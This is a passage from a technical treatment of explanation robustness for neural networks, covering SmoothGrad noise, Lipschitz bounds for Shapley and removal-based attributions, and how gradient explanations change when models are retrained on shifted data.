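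The original *SmoothGrad* paper recommends setting the noise level σ to 10% to 20% of the input range but reports that the ideal level depends on the image. *NoiseGrad* (2021) found that this much noise pushes inputs across the decision boundary and lowers accuracy considerably, so the average includes gradients at points where the model predicts another class. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an adaptive method to replace the manual choice of σ.

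In their analysis of SmoothGrad, Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring the gradients before averaging them. They also propose two ways to address the dependence on σ. The first is to choose the σ at which the filter best matches the model's spectrum. The second, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over many values of σ drawn evenly between zero and a maximum.

A test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer compared these methods by deletion score, which tracks the model's confidence as pixels are removed in order of importance. A lower score is better. Ordinary SmoothGrad scored 0.213, the squared version 0.209, the version with σ selected for each image 0.170, and SpectralLens 0.149. SpectralLens doesn't depend on a single σ, but the developer still has to choose a range of σ values and how to weight them. The deletion score measures faithfulness, so these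 results don't show whether similar images receive similar attributions.

The filter formula is less convincing for squared gradients. For the single wave, the average squared gradient approaches a²ω²/2 as σ grows. Squares cannot cancel, so averaging does not weaken high frequencies. Changing σ can still change the ranking because a larger σ averages over a wider region, but the band-pass account fits only ordinary SmoothGrad.

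SmoothGrad also permits a robustness bound that requires no training. Suppose the explained output is a probability. The curvature of the averaged model along a unit direction u is

E[f(x + σz)·((u·z)² − 1)]/σ²,

where z is standard normal noise. The factor (u·z)² − 1 has mean zero, so subtracting 1/2 from f changes nothing, and f − 1/2 is never larger than 1/2 in size. The factor's average absolute value is 0.968. The Lipschitz constant of the expected explanation is therefore at most 0.484/σ², whatever the dataset, architecture or weights.

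For σ = 0.1 this gives 48. Two expected explanations cannot differ by more than 0.80/σ, so the bound is informative only for steps shorter than about 1.6σ. The bound does not cover sampling noise.

### Noisy maps and unstable maps

A grainy map for one image doesn't show that similar images receive different maps. A linear model whose weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel has a grainy gradient, but the gradient is the same for every image. Smooth maps can also differ sharply between similar images. Let t be a smooth pattern of weights and let the score be a·sin(ω(t·x)). The gradient is always a multiple of t and therefore smooth, but if ω is large, a tiny change in the image can reverse the gradient's sign and therefore the ranking of the pixels.

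Expected frequency and instability can still fall together when they share a cause. For example, lowering β reduced expected frequency in the experiments above and made explanations less sensitive to noise in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. The two are less consistently related across explanation methods. Muzellec and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and 1,280 ImageNet photographs to measure the distance between the maps for an image and for a noisy copy.

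| Method | Distance between maps | After removing high frequencies from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 0.55 | – |

Removing high frequencies usually reduced the distance, but slightly increased it for Integrated Gradients. RISE, which hides random regions of the image and records the effect on the output, belongs to a group of methods with less high-frequency power than gradient methods, yet its distance was two and a half times that of SmoothGrad. Some of RISE's distance may be sampling noise, because it draws random masks. The distances also depend on the scale of the maps unless the maps are normalised first. Filtering reduces that scale, so part of the reduction in distance may be due to scale alone.

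*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) found no significant correlation between groups of metrics for complexity, robustness and faithfulness on image classifiers. This weakens the inference that complex attributions are unstable, though the paper's complexity metrics do not measure spatial frequency. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) criticises such metrics because they treat each pixel independently and can rank smooth, localised maps as more complex than scattered ones. Expected frequency avoids that problem, but its relation to input robustness needs to be tested by measuring both on the same networks.

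Instability itself can be forecast for untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how strongly the gradients at two inputs correlate when the weights are random. They assume that each input activates half the ReLU units in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. The inputs therefore share half their active units, and the correlation halves with each layer. After L layers it is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections change the factor per layer to 3/4, which raises the ten-layer correlation to 0.06. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. A 100-layer network keeps a correlation of about 0.7 if it also scales the output of each layer by 0.1 before adding it to the skip connection.

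These figures apply to typical pairs of inputs. Nearly identical inputs share more active units, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Even so, depth sharply reduces the agreement between gradients in this theory, whereas it hardly changed the grain of individual maps in the trained Imagenette networks. A developer should therefore not use the grain of a map as a substitute for the agreement between gradients, or the reverse.

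### Simpler explanations and the original network

A method that smooths an explanation in effect explains a smoother substitute for the model. In their work on expected frequency, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the original model's gradients and the substitute's, summed over the data. The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap as the absolute difference in expected frequency between the raw gradient and the explanation. Some of their Imagenette results, again multiplied by 10⁴, are below.

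| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus, β = 0.9: expected frequency | Softplus, β = 0.9: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. On the ReLU network, both Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad gave simpler maps, but with a large gap. The raw gradient of the softplus network was simpler than either and had no gap. However, any raw gradient has zero gap by definition, and this one came from a different network. Training with a smooth activation changes the model instead of the explanation method, which may lower the model's accuracy.

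The estimate also does not account for where the scores fall. Shifting a map sideways leaves its expected frequency unchanged, even if every important pixel ends up in the wrong place. Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it also averages many gradients. A small gap therefore shows that the expected frequencies are similar, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

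Muzellec and colleagues argue that removing high frequencies need not reduce faithfulness. They found that a gradient without its high frequencies predicts the model's response to a change of input almost as well as the full gradient. They then chose a cutoff for each network and method to maximise a faithfulness score based on inserting and deleting pixels. On separate photographs, this filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the input gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly treats fine detail as mostly noise, and adds an image's coarse structure first along the path from the reference.

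The disagreement is about how large a change an explanation should cover. The grain from max-pooling is part of the exact derivative, so removing it is unfaithful for infinitesimal changes. When whole groups of pixels change, the grain's positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and a smoother map can describe the network's response better. A developer has to choose the size of change before she can forecast both robustness and faithfulness, just as she has to choose σ for SmoothGrad.

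## From smooth predictions to robust Shapley and removal-based explanations

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient jumps at every bend. Explanation methods that remove features use only outputs, so their robustness requires a limit on the model's slope but not on its curvature, which is a weaker condition than gradient methods need. In the loan model, the gradient attribution has no finite Lipschitz constant, whereas the Shapley attribution with zero as the reference has one of about 3.4, hardly more than the prediction's 3.2.

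### Smoothness and astuteness over the data

A single extreme pair of inputs can determine a Lipschitz constant, even if nothing like it occurs in practice. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore work with probabilities. Draw two inputs x and x′ from the data distribution and keep the pair only if they are at most r apart. The model f is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if

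P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the share of nearby pairs that may violate the limit. Astuteness applies the same idea to the attribution φ:

A(r, λ) = P( ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ).

An astuteness of 0.95 at λ = 2 means that for 95% of nearby pairs, the attributions differ by at most twice the distance between the inputs.

Astuteness can be high even when the attribution has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the loan model, applicants on the same side of the line x₁ = x₂ have identical gradients, while those on opposite sides have gradients 4.2 apart. At λ = 10, a pair fails only if the applicants are on opposite sides and less than 0.42 apart, which may be rare. But if correcting a small error moves an applicant across the line, she and her corrected self form such a pair, so her attribution can change sharply even when astuteness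 is high.

The radius r matters for the same reason. In their experiments, Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs count as nearby. Most of these pairs are probably much farther apart than an application and its corrected version.

### The proof for Shapley values

For SHAP, the theorem limits the change in the attributions to 2·d^(1/p)·L times the distance between the inputs, where d is the number of features and p sets the norm (p = 2 gives Euclidean distance). The argument is easiest to follow if L holds for every pair of inputs.

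Write f_S(x) for the output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest are set to zero. The Shapley weights w_S for feature i sum to one, so the change in its score is a difference of two weighted averages:

φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = Σ w_S [f_{S∪{i}}(x) − f_{S∪{i}}(x′)] − Σ w_S [f_S(x) − f_S(x′)].

Let D be the largest value of |f_S(x) − f_S(x′)| over all sets S. Neither average can exceed D in absolute value, so the score changes by at most 2D.

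Setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot move the inputs farther apart, so the Lipschitz condition gives D ≤ L·‖x − x′‖. Each score therefore changes by at most 2L·‖x − x′‖, and the p-norm of the change across all d scores is at most d^(1/p) times this bound, which completes the proof.

A single-feature removal score is also a difference between two outputs, so it has the same factor. RISE averages the output over random masks that keep feature i and subtracts nothing, so its factor is only d^(1/p)·L. All three limits apply after training because L depends on the weights.

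### Two gaps in the probabilistic version

Khan and colleagues claim more than this for SHAP and single-feature removal. They conclude that if a model is smooth for a share 1 − α of nearby data pairs, its explanations are astute with probability 1 − α for single-feature removal and 1 − β for SHAP, where β is at least α.

However, the proof requires smoothness at masked inputs, which the data may not contain. Suppose every applicant's income shortfall equals her debt, and the model's score is 10(x₁ − x₂). Every applicant then scores zero, so the Lipschitz condition holds on the data for any L above zero. But the Shapley values of an applicant at (t, t) are (10t, −10t), which change ten times as fast as the input. The theorem's factor of 2√2·L can therefore be arbitrarily small even though the true factor is 10. The result is nearly the same if the applicants are scattered slightly around the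 line x₁ = x₂.

A lemma meant to justify the step states that β approaches α when exact zeros are rare in the data. Its proof counts the masked inputs whose unmasked originals violate the Lipschitz condition, without checking the model at the masked inputs themselves. If zeros are rare, the data contain almost no evidence about masked inputs. The theorem for single-feature removal supposedly needs no extra assumption, but its proof assumes that f(x) changes more than the masked output does, even though f(x) does not change at all in the example.

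The other gap is that the lemma is about masked inputs in general, but the proof applies it to whichever mask gives the largest change for each pair. With ten features there are 1,024 masks. If each mask violates the condition for a different 1/1,024 of the pairs, a random mask fails about 0.1% of the time, yet every pair has a mask that fails. For RISE, Khan and colleagues claim only the deterministic case, α = 0, in which no pair violates the condition. The SHAP proof takes the same maximum over masks, so it needs the same restriction.

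Keeping the Shapley average instead of the maximum gives a weaker but sound result. Suppose the output is a probability and the masks that violate the condition for a given pair carry a share q of the weight. Each score then changes by at most 2L·‖x − x′‖ + 2q. If q averages 0.1% over all pairs, q exceeds 1% for at most a tenth of them. To estimate q, the developer has to test the model on masked inputs.

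Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, avoid both gaps by assuming a single L for all possible inputs, realistic or not. With zeros or any other fixed reference, they obtain the same factors for Euclidean distance: 2√d·L for Shapley values and single-feature removal, and √d·L for RISE. They also obtain 2√d·L for the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contributions over all sets with equal weight.

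### How loose the factor is

With 100 features, Euclidean distance and L = 1, the bound's factor for Shapley values is 20. For a linear model f(x) = w·x with a reference of zero, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢxᵢ, so the true factor is the largest absolute weight. L is the length of the weight vector, which is never smaller. If one weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the true factor is 1. If all 100 weights are 0.1, L is still 1 but the true factor is 0.1, so the bound is 200 times too large.

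For single-feature removal, some models come close to the limit. In such a model, a small step raises f(x) at the full rate L and lowers the output at each of the 100 inputs with one feature removed. This is possible with L = 1 because these inputs can be far from x and from one another. If the step is spread evenly over the features, every score rises by 1.995 times the step's length, and the total factor is 19.95.

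Shapley values cannot behave this way, because a change in f_S raises the scores of the features in S and lowers those of the others. A tighter bound uses this cancellation. Take any unit vector u and measure the change in the attribution along it. If S has s members and there are N sets of that size, the change in f_S enters with the weight

(mean of u over S − mean of u over the other features) / N.

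For random sets of size s, the average absolute difference between the two means is at most √(d/(s(d − s)(d − 1))), by the standard formula for the variance of a sample mean. Adding these terms for s from 1 to d − 1, plus a small term for the full set, gives a factor of 2.9·L for 100 features. The factor stays below π·L for any number of features.

For the Banzhaf value, a better factor follows from a lemma that Lin and colleagues prove but do not use in their main theorem. The matrix that turns the 2^d masked outputs into Banzhaf values has a spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length) of 2/2^(d/2). If no masked output changes by more than D, the vector of changes has length at most 2^(d/2)·D. The resulting change in the vector of Banzhaf values has length at most the product of these two, which is 2D for any number of features.

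| Method, with d = 100 and L = 1 | Published factor | Factor after cancellation | Linear model with 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 20 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf value | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 10 | 10 | 5.05 |

RISE has the smallest published factor but the largest true factor in the linear model. Its scores include the general level of the output, so when the output rises, all 100 scores rise together. This shift doesn't change the ranking of the features, but the astuteness calculation includes all of it.

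If L = 1 and the top two Shapley values are 0.05 apart, swapping their order requires a change of at least 0.035 in the attribution vector. The factor of 20 rules out a swap only for input changes shorter than 0.0018, while the tighter factor of 2.9 rules it out for changes up to 0.012.

### How the method fills in absent features

Lin and colleagues show that marginal removal, which fills in absent features from a background dataset, keeps the factor L because the two inputs being compared receive the same background values. Conditional removal draws the absent features from their distribution given the remaining features. A change in the input therefore also changes the filled-in values, so the factor becomes L + 2BM, where B is the model's largest absolute output and M measures how fast the conditional distribution changes with the remaining features.

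For Gaussian data, the developer can compute a value of M before training, since it depends only on the covariance matrix Σ:

M = ½·√(λmax(Σ⁻¹) − λmin(Σ⁻¹)),

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Independent standardised features give M = 0. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, M equals ½·√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). At correlations of 0.7 and 0.85, it is 0.83 and 1.24. With L = B = 1, the removal factor is then 2.7 and 3.5, and at a correlation of 0.99 it reaches 11.

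At ρ = 1 this bound is infinite because no finite M exists. If x₂ always equals x₁, any change in x₁ moves all the probability to a different value of x₂. Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite bound to a loose inequality in the calculation of M, but a tighter one would not help, because M measures how much probability moves and not how far. For two Gaussian features, a change of δ in x₁ shifts the distribution of x₂ by only ρδ. Every filled-in input therefore moves by δ·√(1 + ρ²), and the removal factor is at most √(1 + ρ²)·L, or 1.31 at ρ = 0.85. It never exceeds 1.42 for this pair, so correlation need not make conditional removal much less robust to input changes.

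Lin and colleagues also bound the effect of changing the model. If no output differs by more than ε between two models, their Shapley values for the same input differ by at most 2√d·ε. Here ε is the maximum over all possible inputs for fixed or marginal references, but only over realistic inputs for conditional removal. With 100 features and ε = 0.05, the published limit is 1.0, which is too loose to be of much use when the output is a probability. The cancellation argument also applies here and lowers the limit to 0.14.

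In their test, two logistic regressions with four features had coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The first two features were identical in the data, so the models agreed on every realistic input. Their Shapley values were nearly equal with conditional removal but differed widely with the other two kinds of removal, which credit whichever feature has the coefficient of 5. The advantage of conditional removal shrank as the correlation between the first two features fell.

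This advantage depends on knowing the conditional distribution. Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes exact values, but for a wine dataset they had to train a separate neural network to approximate them. Conditional removal also hides which of two duplicate features the model uses. That is reasonable when the applicant wants to know what information counted against her, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which column the model uses.

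### Tests against measured explanations

Khan and colleagues tested their forecast on seven datasets. Three were simulated, two were tables of measurements (rice grains and telescope signals), and two were collections of small images (MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained two-layer and four-layer neural networks, a linear classifier and a support vector machine on each dataset. They explained the models with SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, which estimates the effect of removing single features.

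They first estimated the share of nearby pairs that satisfied the Lipschitz condition at each of a range of values of L. The theorems turn this share into a minimum astuteness at each λ. They summarised the result as the area under the curve of astuteness against λ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecast area is the same for all three methods.

| Dataset and classifier | Forecast | SHAP | RISE | CXPlain |
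|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Skin (simulated), linear | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.994 |
| Orange Skin, four-layer | 0.480 | 0.969 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Orange Skin, two-layer | 0.369 | 0.954 | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Orange Skin, support vector machine | 0.184 | 0.945 | 0.813 | 0.917 |
| Rice, two-layer | 0.803 | 0.962 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| Rice, linear | 0.800 | 0.968 | 0.901 | 0.962 |
| Rice, four-layer | 0.793 | 0.932 | 0.824 | 0.932 |
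| Rice, support vector machine | 0.715 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.970 |

The observed area exceeded the forecast in all 84 combinations of dataset, classifier and method. The difference ranged from 0.003, for CXPlain with a two-layer network on the simulated Switch data, to 0.761, for SHAP with the support vector machine on Orange Skin. These results are a weak test of the theorems, because a limit this loose can hold in practice even when its proof has gaps.

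The forecast is somewhat more useful for comparing classifiers on the same data. On Orange Skin, the simulated Nonlinear Additive data and MNIST, it ranked the classifiers in the same order as SHAP's measured astuteness, although the measured areas differed by at most 0.05. On Rice, the classifier with the lowest forecast had the highest measured area for SHAP. The forecast was worse for comparing datasets. For the four-layer network, it was 0.793 on Rice and 0.469 on MNIST, but SHAP's measured area was higher on MNIST (0.992) than on Rice (0.932).

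RISE usually had the lowest astuteness of the three methods, even though it has the smallest factor in the theorems. The common shift in its scores probably explains part of this. The theory does not cover LIME's usual version for tables, because that version sorts feature values into bins and two almost equal inputs can fall into different bins.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues trained the four-layer network with a limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. After every update, the training program shrank any weight matrix that exceeded the limit. With a tighter limit, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ, as expected from the theorems. On MNIST, a loose limit lowered test accuracy only from 97.6% to 96.9%, but a tight limit lowered it to 80.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.7% with no limit, 49.1% with the loose limit and 32.8% with the tight one.

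Part of the gain in astuteness may come only from flatter outputs, since even a network with a constant output has perfect astuteness. Flatter outputs shrink every change in the attributions without making the ranking of features steadier.

Experiments with weight decay provide better evidence, because Lin and colleagues also measured its effect with correlations, which do not depend on scale. They trained small networks on MNIST and on data for 4,898 white wines with 11 features each, using weight decay from 0 to 0.01. The more weight decay they used, the less the Shapley values changed when they added random noise to the input. This held for every kind of removal they tried, and accuracy changed little. They found similar trends in larger networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though strong weight decay reduced accuracy on Imagenette.

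In a logistic regression with a known L, they could also check the bound directly. The largest change among 2,500 pairs of inputs at each distance stayed below the bound. When they multiplied the coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the slope of the observed maximum rose in proportion.

### Whether the architecture determines L

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer can multiply the size of a change in its input by at most its own Lipschitz constant. L is therefore at most the product of these constants. A weight matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, and ReLU and softplus never enlarge a change, so in a plain network L is at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms.

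The product of the layers' constants is often far larger than the network's true constant because successive layers may amplify different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and the next doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they double the length of any change. Six such layers in alternation have a product of 64 and a true constant of 8. Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is easier to compute and which weight decay controls, loosens the bound further. A 100 × 100 rotation matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10, so six of them have a true constant of 1 and a Frobenius product of one million.

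The product depends on the trained weights, so the architecture alone does not determine it. If the final loss meets the condition used earlier for the Hessian, weight decay of strength γ gives a bound in advance, because the sum of the squared weights is then at most (2 ln 2)/γ. For one hidden layer, the product of the two Frobenius norms is at most half that sum, so L ≤ (ln 2)/γ, which is 139 for γ = 0.005. Converting the score to a probability divides this bound by four, to about 35, which is still informative only for input changes shorter than 0.03.

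Constrained training gives a much stronger forecast. If training keeps the spectral norm of every layer at or below 1, then L ≤ 1 for any dataset and any depth. By the cancellation argument, the Shapley values can then change by at most π times the distance between the inputs. The developer knows this bound before training, but a tight constraint can reduce accuracy, as the figures above show.

The developer can estimate L by sampling only once the model exists. She computes the ratio of output change to input change for many pairs of inputs, but the largest ratio found is only a lower bound on L. Sampling is better suited to the probabilistic definition. If 1,000 independent pairs contain no violation, she can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. To use this rate for Shapley values, she should also draw masked pairs according to the Shapley weights.

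In networks with normalisation layers, weight norms alone don't bound L. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that with batch normalisation, L can grow exponentially with depth even if the activations are linear and every weight matrix is a rotation or reflection, which makes the product of the weight norms exactly 1.

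Batch normalisation divides each column of values in a batch by the column's length. Two columns of length 0.01 that point in opposite directions both become length 1, so the layer magnifies the difference between them a hundredfold. Implementations limit this by adding a small constant to the squared length before taking the square root, but with a constant of 10⁻⁵, one layer can still magnify a difference up to 316 times.

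In their proof, Soleymani and colleagues compare two almost identical batches. The columns of the first are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is an exact linear combination of the others, while the columns of the second are just barely independent. Mixing and rescaling columns cannot make dependent columns independent, so the first batch stays dependent through all layers. Suitable weights make the columns of the second batch more clearly independent at each layer. After m layers, the outputs are a fixed distance apart, even though the difference between the inputs can be exponentially small in m.

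This is a worst-case result, with weights chosen to produce the growth. In the experiments, the growth appeared for the constructed pairs but not for random nearby pairs, where even the 95th percentile of the ratios stayed almost flat as depth increased. Sampling would therefore miss the large L, and the same network would count as smooth under the probabilistic definition.

The theorem also treats normalisation as computed from each batch, as in training. A deployed network usually applies averages stored during training, which turns batch normalisation into a fixed rescaling. The network's L is then finite and the product rule works again, provided that the developer includes the rescaling factors and does not only limit the weight matrices.

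Soleymani and colleagues prove the same exponential growth when the input stays fixed and the weights change. Two batch-normalised networks can therefore have almost identical weights but very different outputs. Similar weights in these networks are not enough to apply Lin and colleagues' bound on model changes, which requires similar outputs.

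## How explanations move when a model is retrained on changed data

Lin and colleagues bounded the change in Shapley values when the outputs of two models differ by at most ε, but a lender who plans to retrain next year doesn't know ε. Meyer and colleagues start from the data instead. They first bound how far new data can move the model's weights, then how far a change in the weights can move the input gradient. Their theory covers fine-tuning, in which training resumes from the old weights on the new data until the loss converges.

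### From changed data to changed weights

The matching distance D between an old dataset and a new one of equal size is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each old record with a new one. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to all 23 features of a loan dataset moves each record by about 0.47, so D is at most about 0.47.

The paper's definition sums the distances, but the proof in its supplement averages them over the records. For 9,871 loan records, the sum is 9,871 times the average. The bound contains a square root, so using the sum makes it 99 times as large. The average makes more sense, because duplicating every record in both datasets would double the sum but leave the training minimum unchanged.

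The definition also pairs inputs alone, while the proof compares inputs together with their labels. The distance has to include the labels, because otherwise two datasets with the same applicants but opposite outcomes would be at distance zero.

Training minimises the average loss plus γ‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of all weights. (This penalty is twice the (γ/2)·R² used earlier.) Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the first model's loss as a function of the record. The theorem is then

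‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·D/γ) + C,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the old and new weights.

The proof compares losses. Moving the records by D on average raises the loss of the old weights by at most L·D. The new weights lie at the bottom of the new loss surface, which weight decay is supposed to make at least as steep as γ‖θ − θ₂‖². The old weights can only be as far from the bottom as their excess loss allows, so

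γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² ≤ L·D + (old minimum loss − new minimum loss).

Taking the square root and splitting it into two terms gives the theorem, where C is the square root of the difference in minimum losses divided by γ.

Meyer and colleagues expect C to be very small in practice, but it can be as large as the first term. On the old data, θ₁ has a loss no higher than θ₂ does, and the loss of θ₂ there exceeds the new minimum by at most L₂·D, where L₂ belongs to the second model. Writing L₁ for the first model's constant gives a bound with no unexplained term:

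‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √((L₁ + L₂)·D/γ).

The theorem assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training always finds a unique minimum. Neural networks violate the uniqueness assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the loss without the penalty curves upwards in every direction at θ₂. Since θ₂ minimises the loss with the penalty, the unpenalised loss can curve downwards there and cancel the curvature that weight decay adds. This step is sound for convex losses, such as that of logistic regression.

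Much of the effect of γ follows from a simpler argument that needs neither assumption. If both training runs end with a total loss of at most ln 2, as in the earlier guarantee for the Hessian, each weight vector has length at most √(ln 2/γ). The two are therefore at most 1.67/√γ apart, whatever the data. This limit depends on γ in exactly the same way as the theorem's bound. With equal constants L, the theorem gives a tighter bound only if L·D is below about 1.4, which for the noisy loan data requires L below 2.9.

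### From changed weights to changed gradients

The second step repeats the earlier Hessian argument, except that the weights move in a straight line from θ₁ to θ₂ and the input stays fixed. A matrix of mixed derivatives gives the rate at which the input gradient changes with each weight. The average change in the gradient is therefore at most the length of the weight change multiplied by the sensitivity S, which is the average norm of this matrix over the inputs and that line.

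For a network with one hidden layer and inputs that are independent standard normal variables, Meyer and colleagues derive

S ≤ ‖θ‖ + β·φ(θ),

where both norms are averages over the same line. Here φ is the path norm. A path runs from input i through hidden unit j to the output, and its weight is the product aⱼwᵢⱼ. Squaring these products, adding them up and taking the root gives φ.

Even in a linear network, changing an output weight changes the gradient in proportion to the unit's input weights, and changing an input weight changes it in proportion to the output weight. These direct effects contribute at most ‖θ‖, which gives one of the two terms. The other term, with β, arises because changing an input weight also moves the unit's bend and so alters its gate, an effect limited by the activation's curvature.

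The proof contains two errors in this second term, and they nearly cancel in the experiments. Moving the bend has an effect proportional to the length of the input, which is about √d for d standard normal features, but the proof drops one of two sums over the features and loses this factor. It also takes β as the largest second derivative of softplus, when the correct value is β/4. With both corrections, the bound becomes

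S ≤ ‖θ‖ + (√d/4)·β·φ(θ).

With 16 features, this equals the published formula. Two of the test datasets have 18 and 23 features, which make the second term 6% and 20% larger than in the published formula. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, the second term is 14 times as large.

The earlier network has 50 hidden units, output weights of 0.1 and input-weight norms of 1. With 23 inputs, ‖θ‖ is 7.1 and φ is 0.71, so S is at most 15.6 at β = 10 and 11.3 at β = 5. Halving β lowers this limit by about a quarter, whereas it halved the limit on the Hessian. For ReLU, the limit on S is infinite.

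Combining the two steps gives very large upper bounds. With the noisy loan data, γ = 0.001 and a loss constant of 1 for both models, the bound is 31 for the change in the weights and about 480 for the average change in the gradient. But the gradient of the 50-unit network is never longer than 5, so if the new weights are of similar size, the two gradients can't differ by more than 10.

The theory is more useful for predicting the direction of each effect, and Meyer and colleagues claim only that much. Explanations should change less if the data shift is smaller, γ is larger, β is smaller, or the first model is less sensitive to its inputs. The developer can estimate D in advance from earlier updates to her data, but she learns L₂ and the new weights only after retraining.

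### The experiments on life expectancy, loans and income

The experiments used three binary classification datasets. The WHO data contain 2,928 records with 18 health and economic features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC contains 9,871 loan applicants with 23 features, and Adult Income contains 32,561 people with six features. All the neural networks had five layers of 50 units.

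For HELOC and Adult, Meyer and colleagues simulated a data shift by adding Gaussian noise to the training records. In each of ten trials, they compared one base model with ten models trained on different noisy copies. For WHO, they compared a model trained on records from before 2012 with one trained on the full dataset. This shift is more realistic, but the two datasets differ in size, so their records can't be matched one to one and the paper's distance D is undefined. Measuring the shift would require a distance that lets each record match fractions of several others, such as the Wasserstein distance.

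The fine-tuning tests followed the theory as closely as possible, with 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) for the WHO base models. In the retraining tests, the second model started from the same random weights as the first, and the WHO models trained for only 80 epochs. The table gives the average Euclidean changes on WHO, and the last column is the ratio of the two retraining averages.

| Network | Fine-tuning: weights | Fine-tuning: gradient | Retraining: weights | Retraining: gradient | Retraining: gradient ÷ weights |
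|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, γ = 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 | 0.074 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 0.043 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Softplus, β = 10, γ = 0.001 | 1.37 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 0.102 | 0.039 |
| Softplus, β = 5, γ = 0.001 | 1.23 | 0.070 | 1.97 | 0.076 | 0.039 |

Test accuracy stayed between about 91% and 94%, and all the changes go in the direction the theory implies, but their sizes don't match the bound. If L stays fixed, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 divides the main term of the weight bound by √10, about 3.2. After retraining, the weight change fell by a factor of only 2.0, but the gradient change fell by a factor of 50. These figures don't refute the theorem, because an upper bound doesn't have to shrink at the same rate as the quantity it limits. They do show that the theorem can't be used to estimate the benefit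 of a larger γ.

An infinite bound was also a poor predictor of large changes. Without weight decay, the weight bound is infinite, but the weights moved only 10% further in fine-tuning than with weight decay of γ = 0.001. With ReLU, the gradient bound is infinite, but the measured change was 0.122, compared with 0.070 for softplus at β = 5.

The last column suggests that each setting worked mainly through the step in which it has the smaller role in the theory. In the theorems, β appears only in the sensitivity of the gradient to the weights. In retraining, replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 5 hardly changed that ratio but reduced the movement of the weights by 44%. A smoother network may have a smaller L, which would help explain the reduced movement. Weight decay appears explicitly only in the bound on the weights, but raising it tenfold reduced the ratio roughly 25-fold and only halved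 the movement of the weights.

The large effect of weight decay is probably due to scale again. In a network with several layers, the gradient is a sum of products of weights, so shrinking every weight matrix shrinks the gradient by a much larger factor.

Measures based on the leading features support this explanation. One such measure, sign agreement, is the share of top features that appear in both models' top lists with the same sign. On WHO, the tenfold increase in γ raised it only from 0.64 to 0.73 for gradient explanations. Softplus with β = 5 and the smaller γ reached 0.77, although its gradients changed about 25 times as much in Euclidean distance as those of the ReLU network with the larger γ. The softplus model would therefore have been better for an applicant who receives a ranked list of features.

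Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning over retraining from scratch. Fine-tuning changed the weights less in every row. Its advantage was smaller for gradients, and at γ = 0.01 it changed them more than retraining did (0.010 against 0.003). The two sets of tests also used different numbers of epochs and learning rates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of starting from the old weights.

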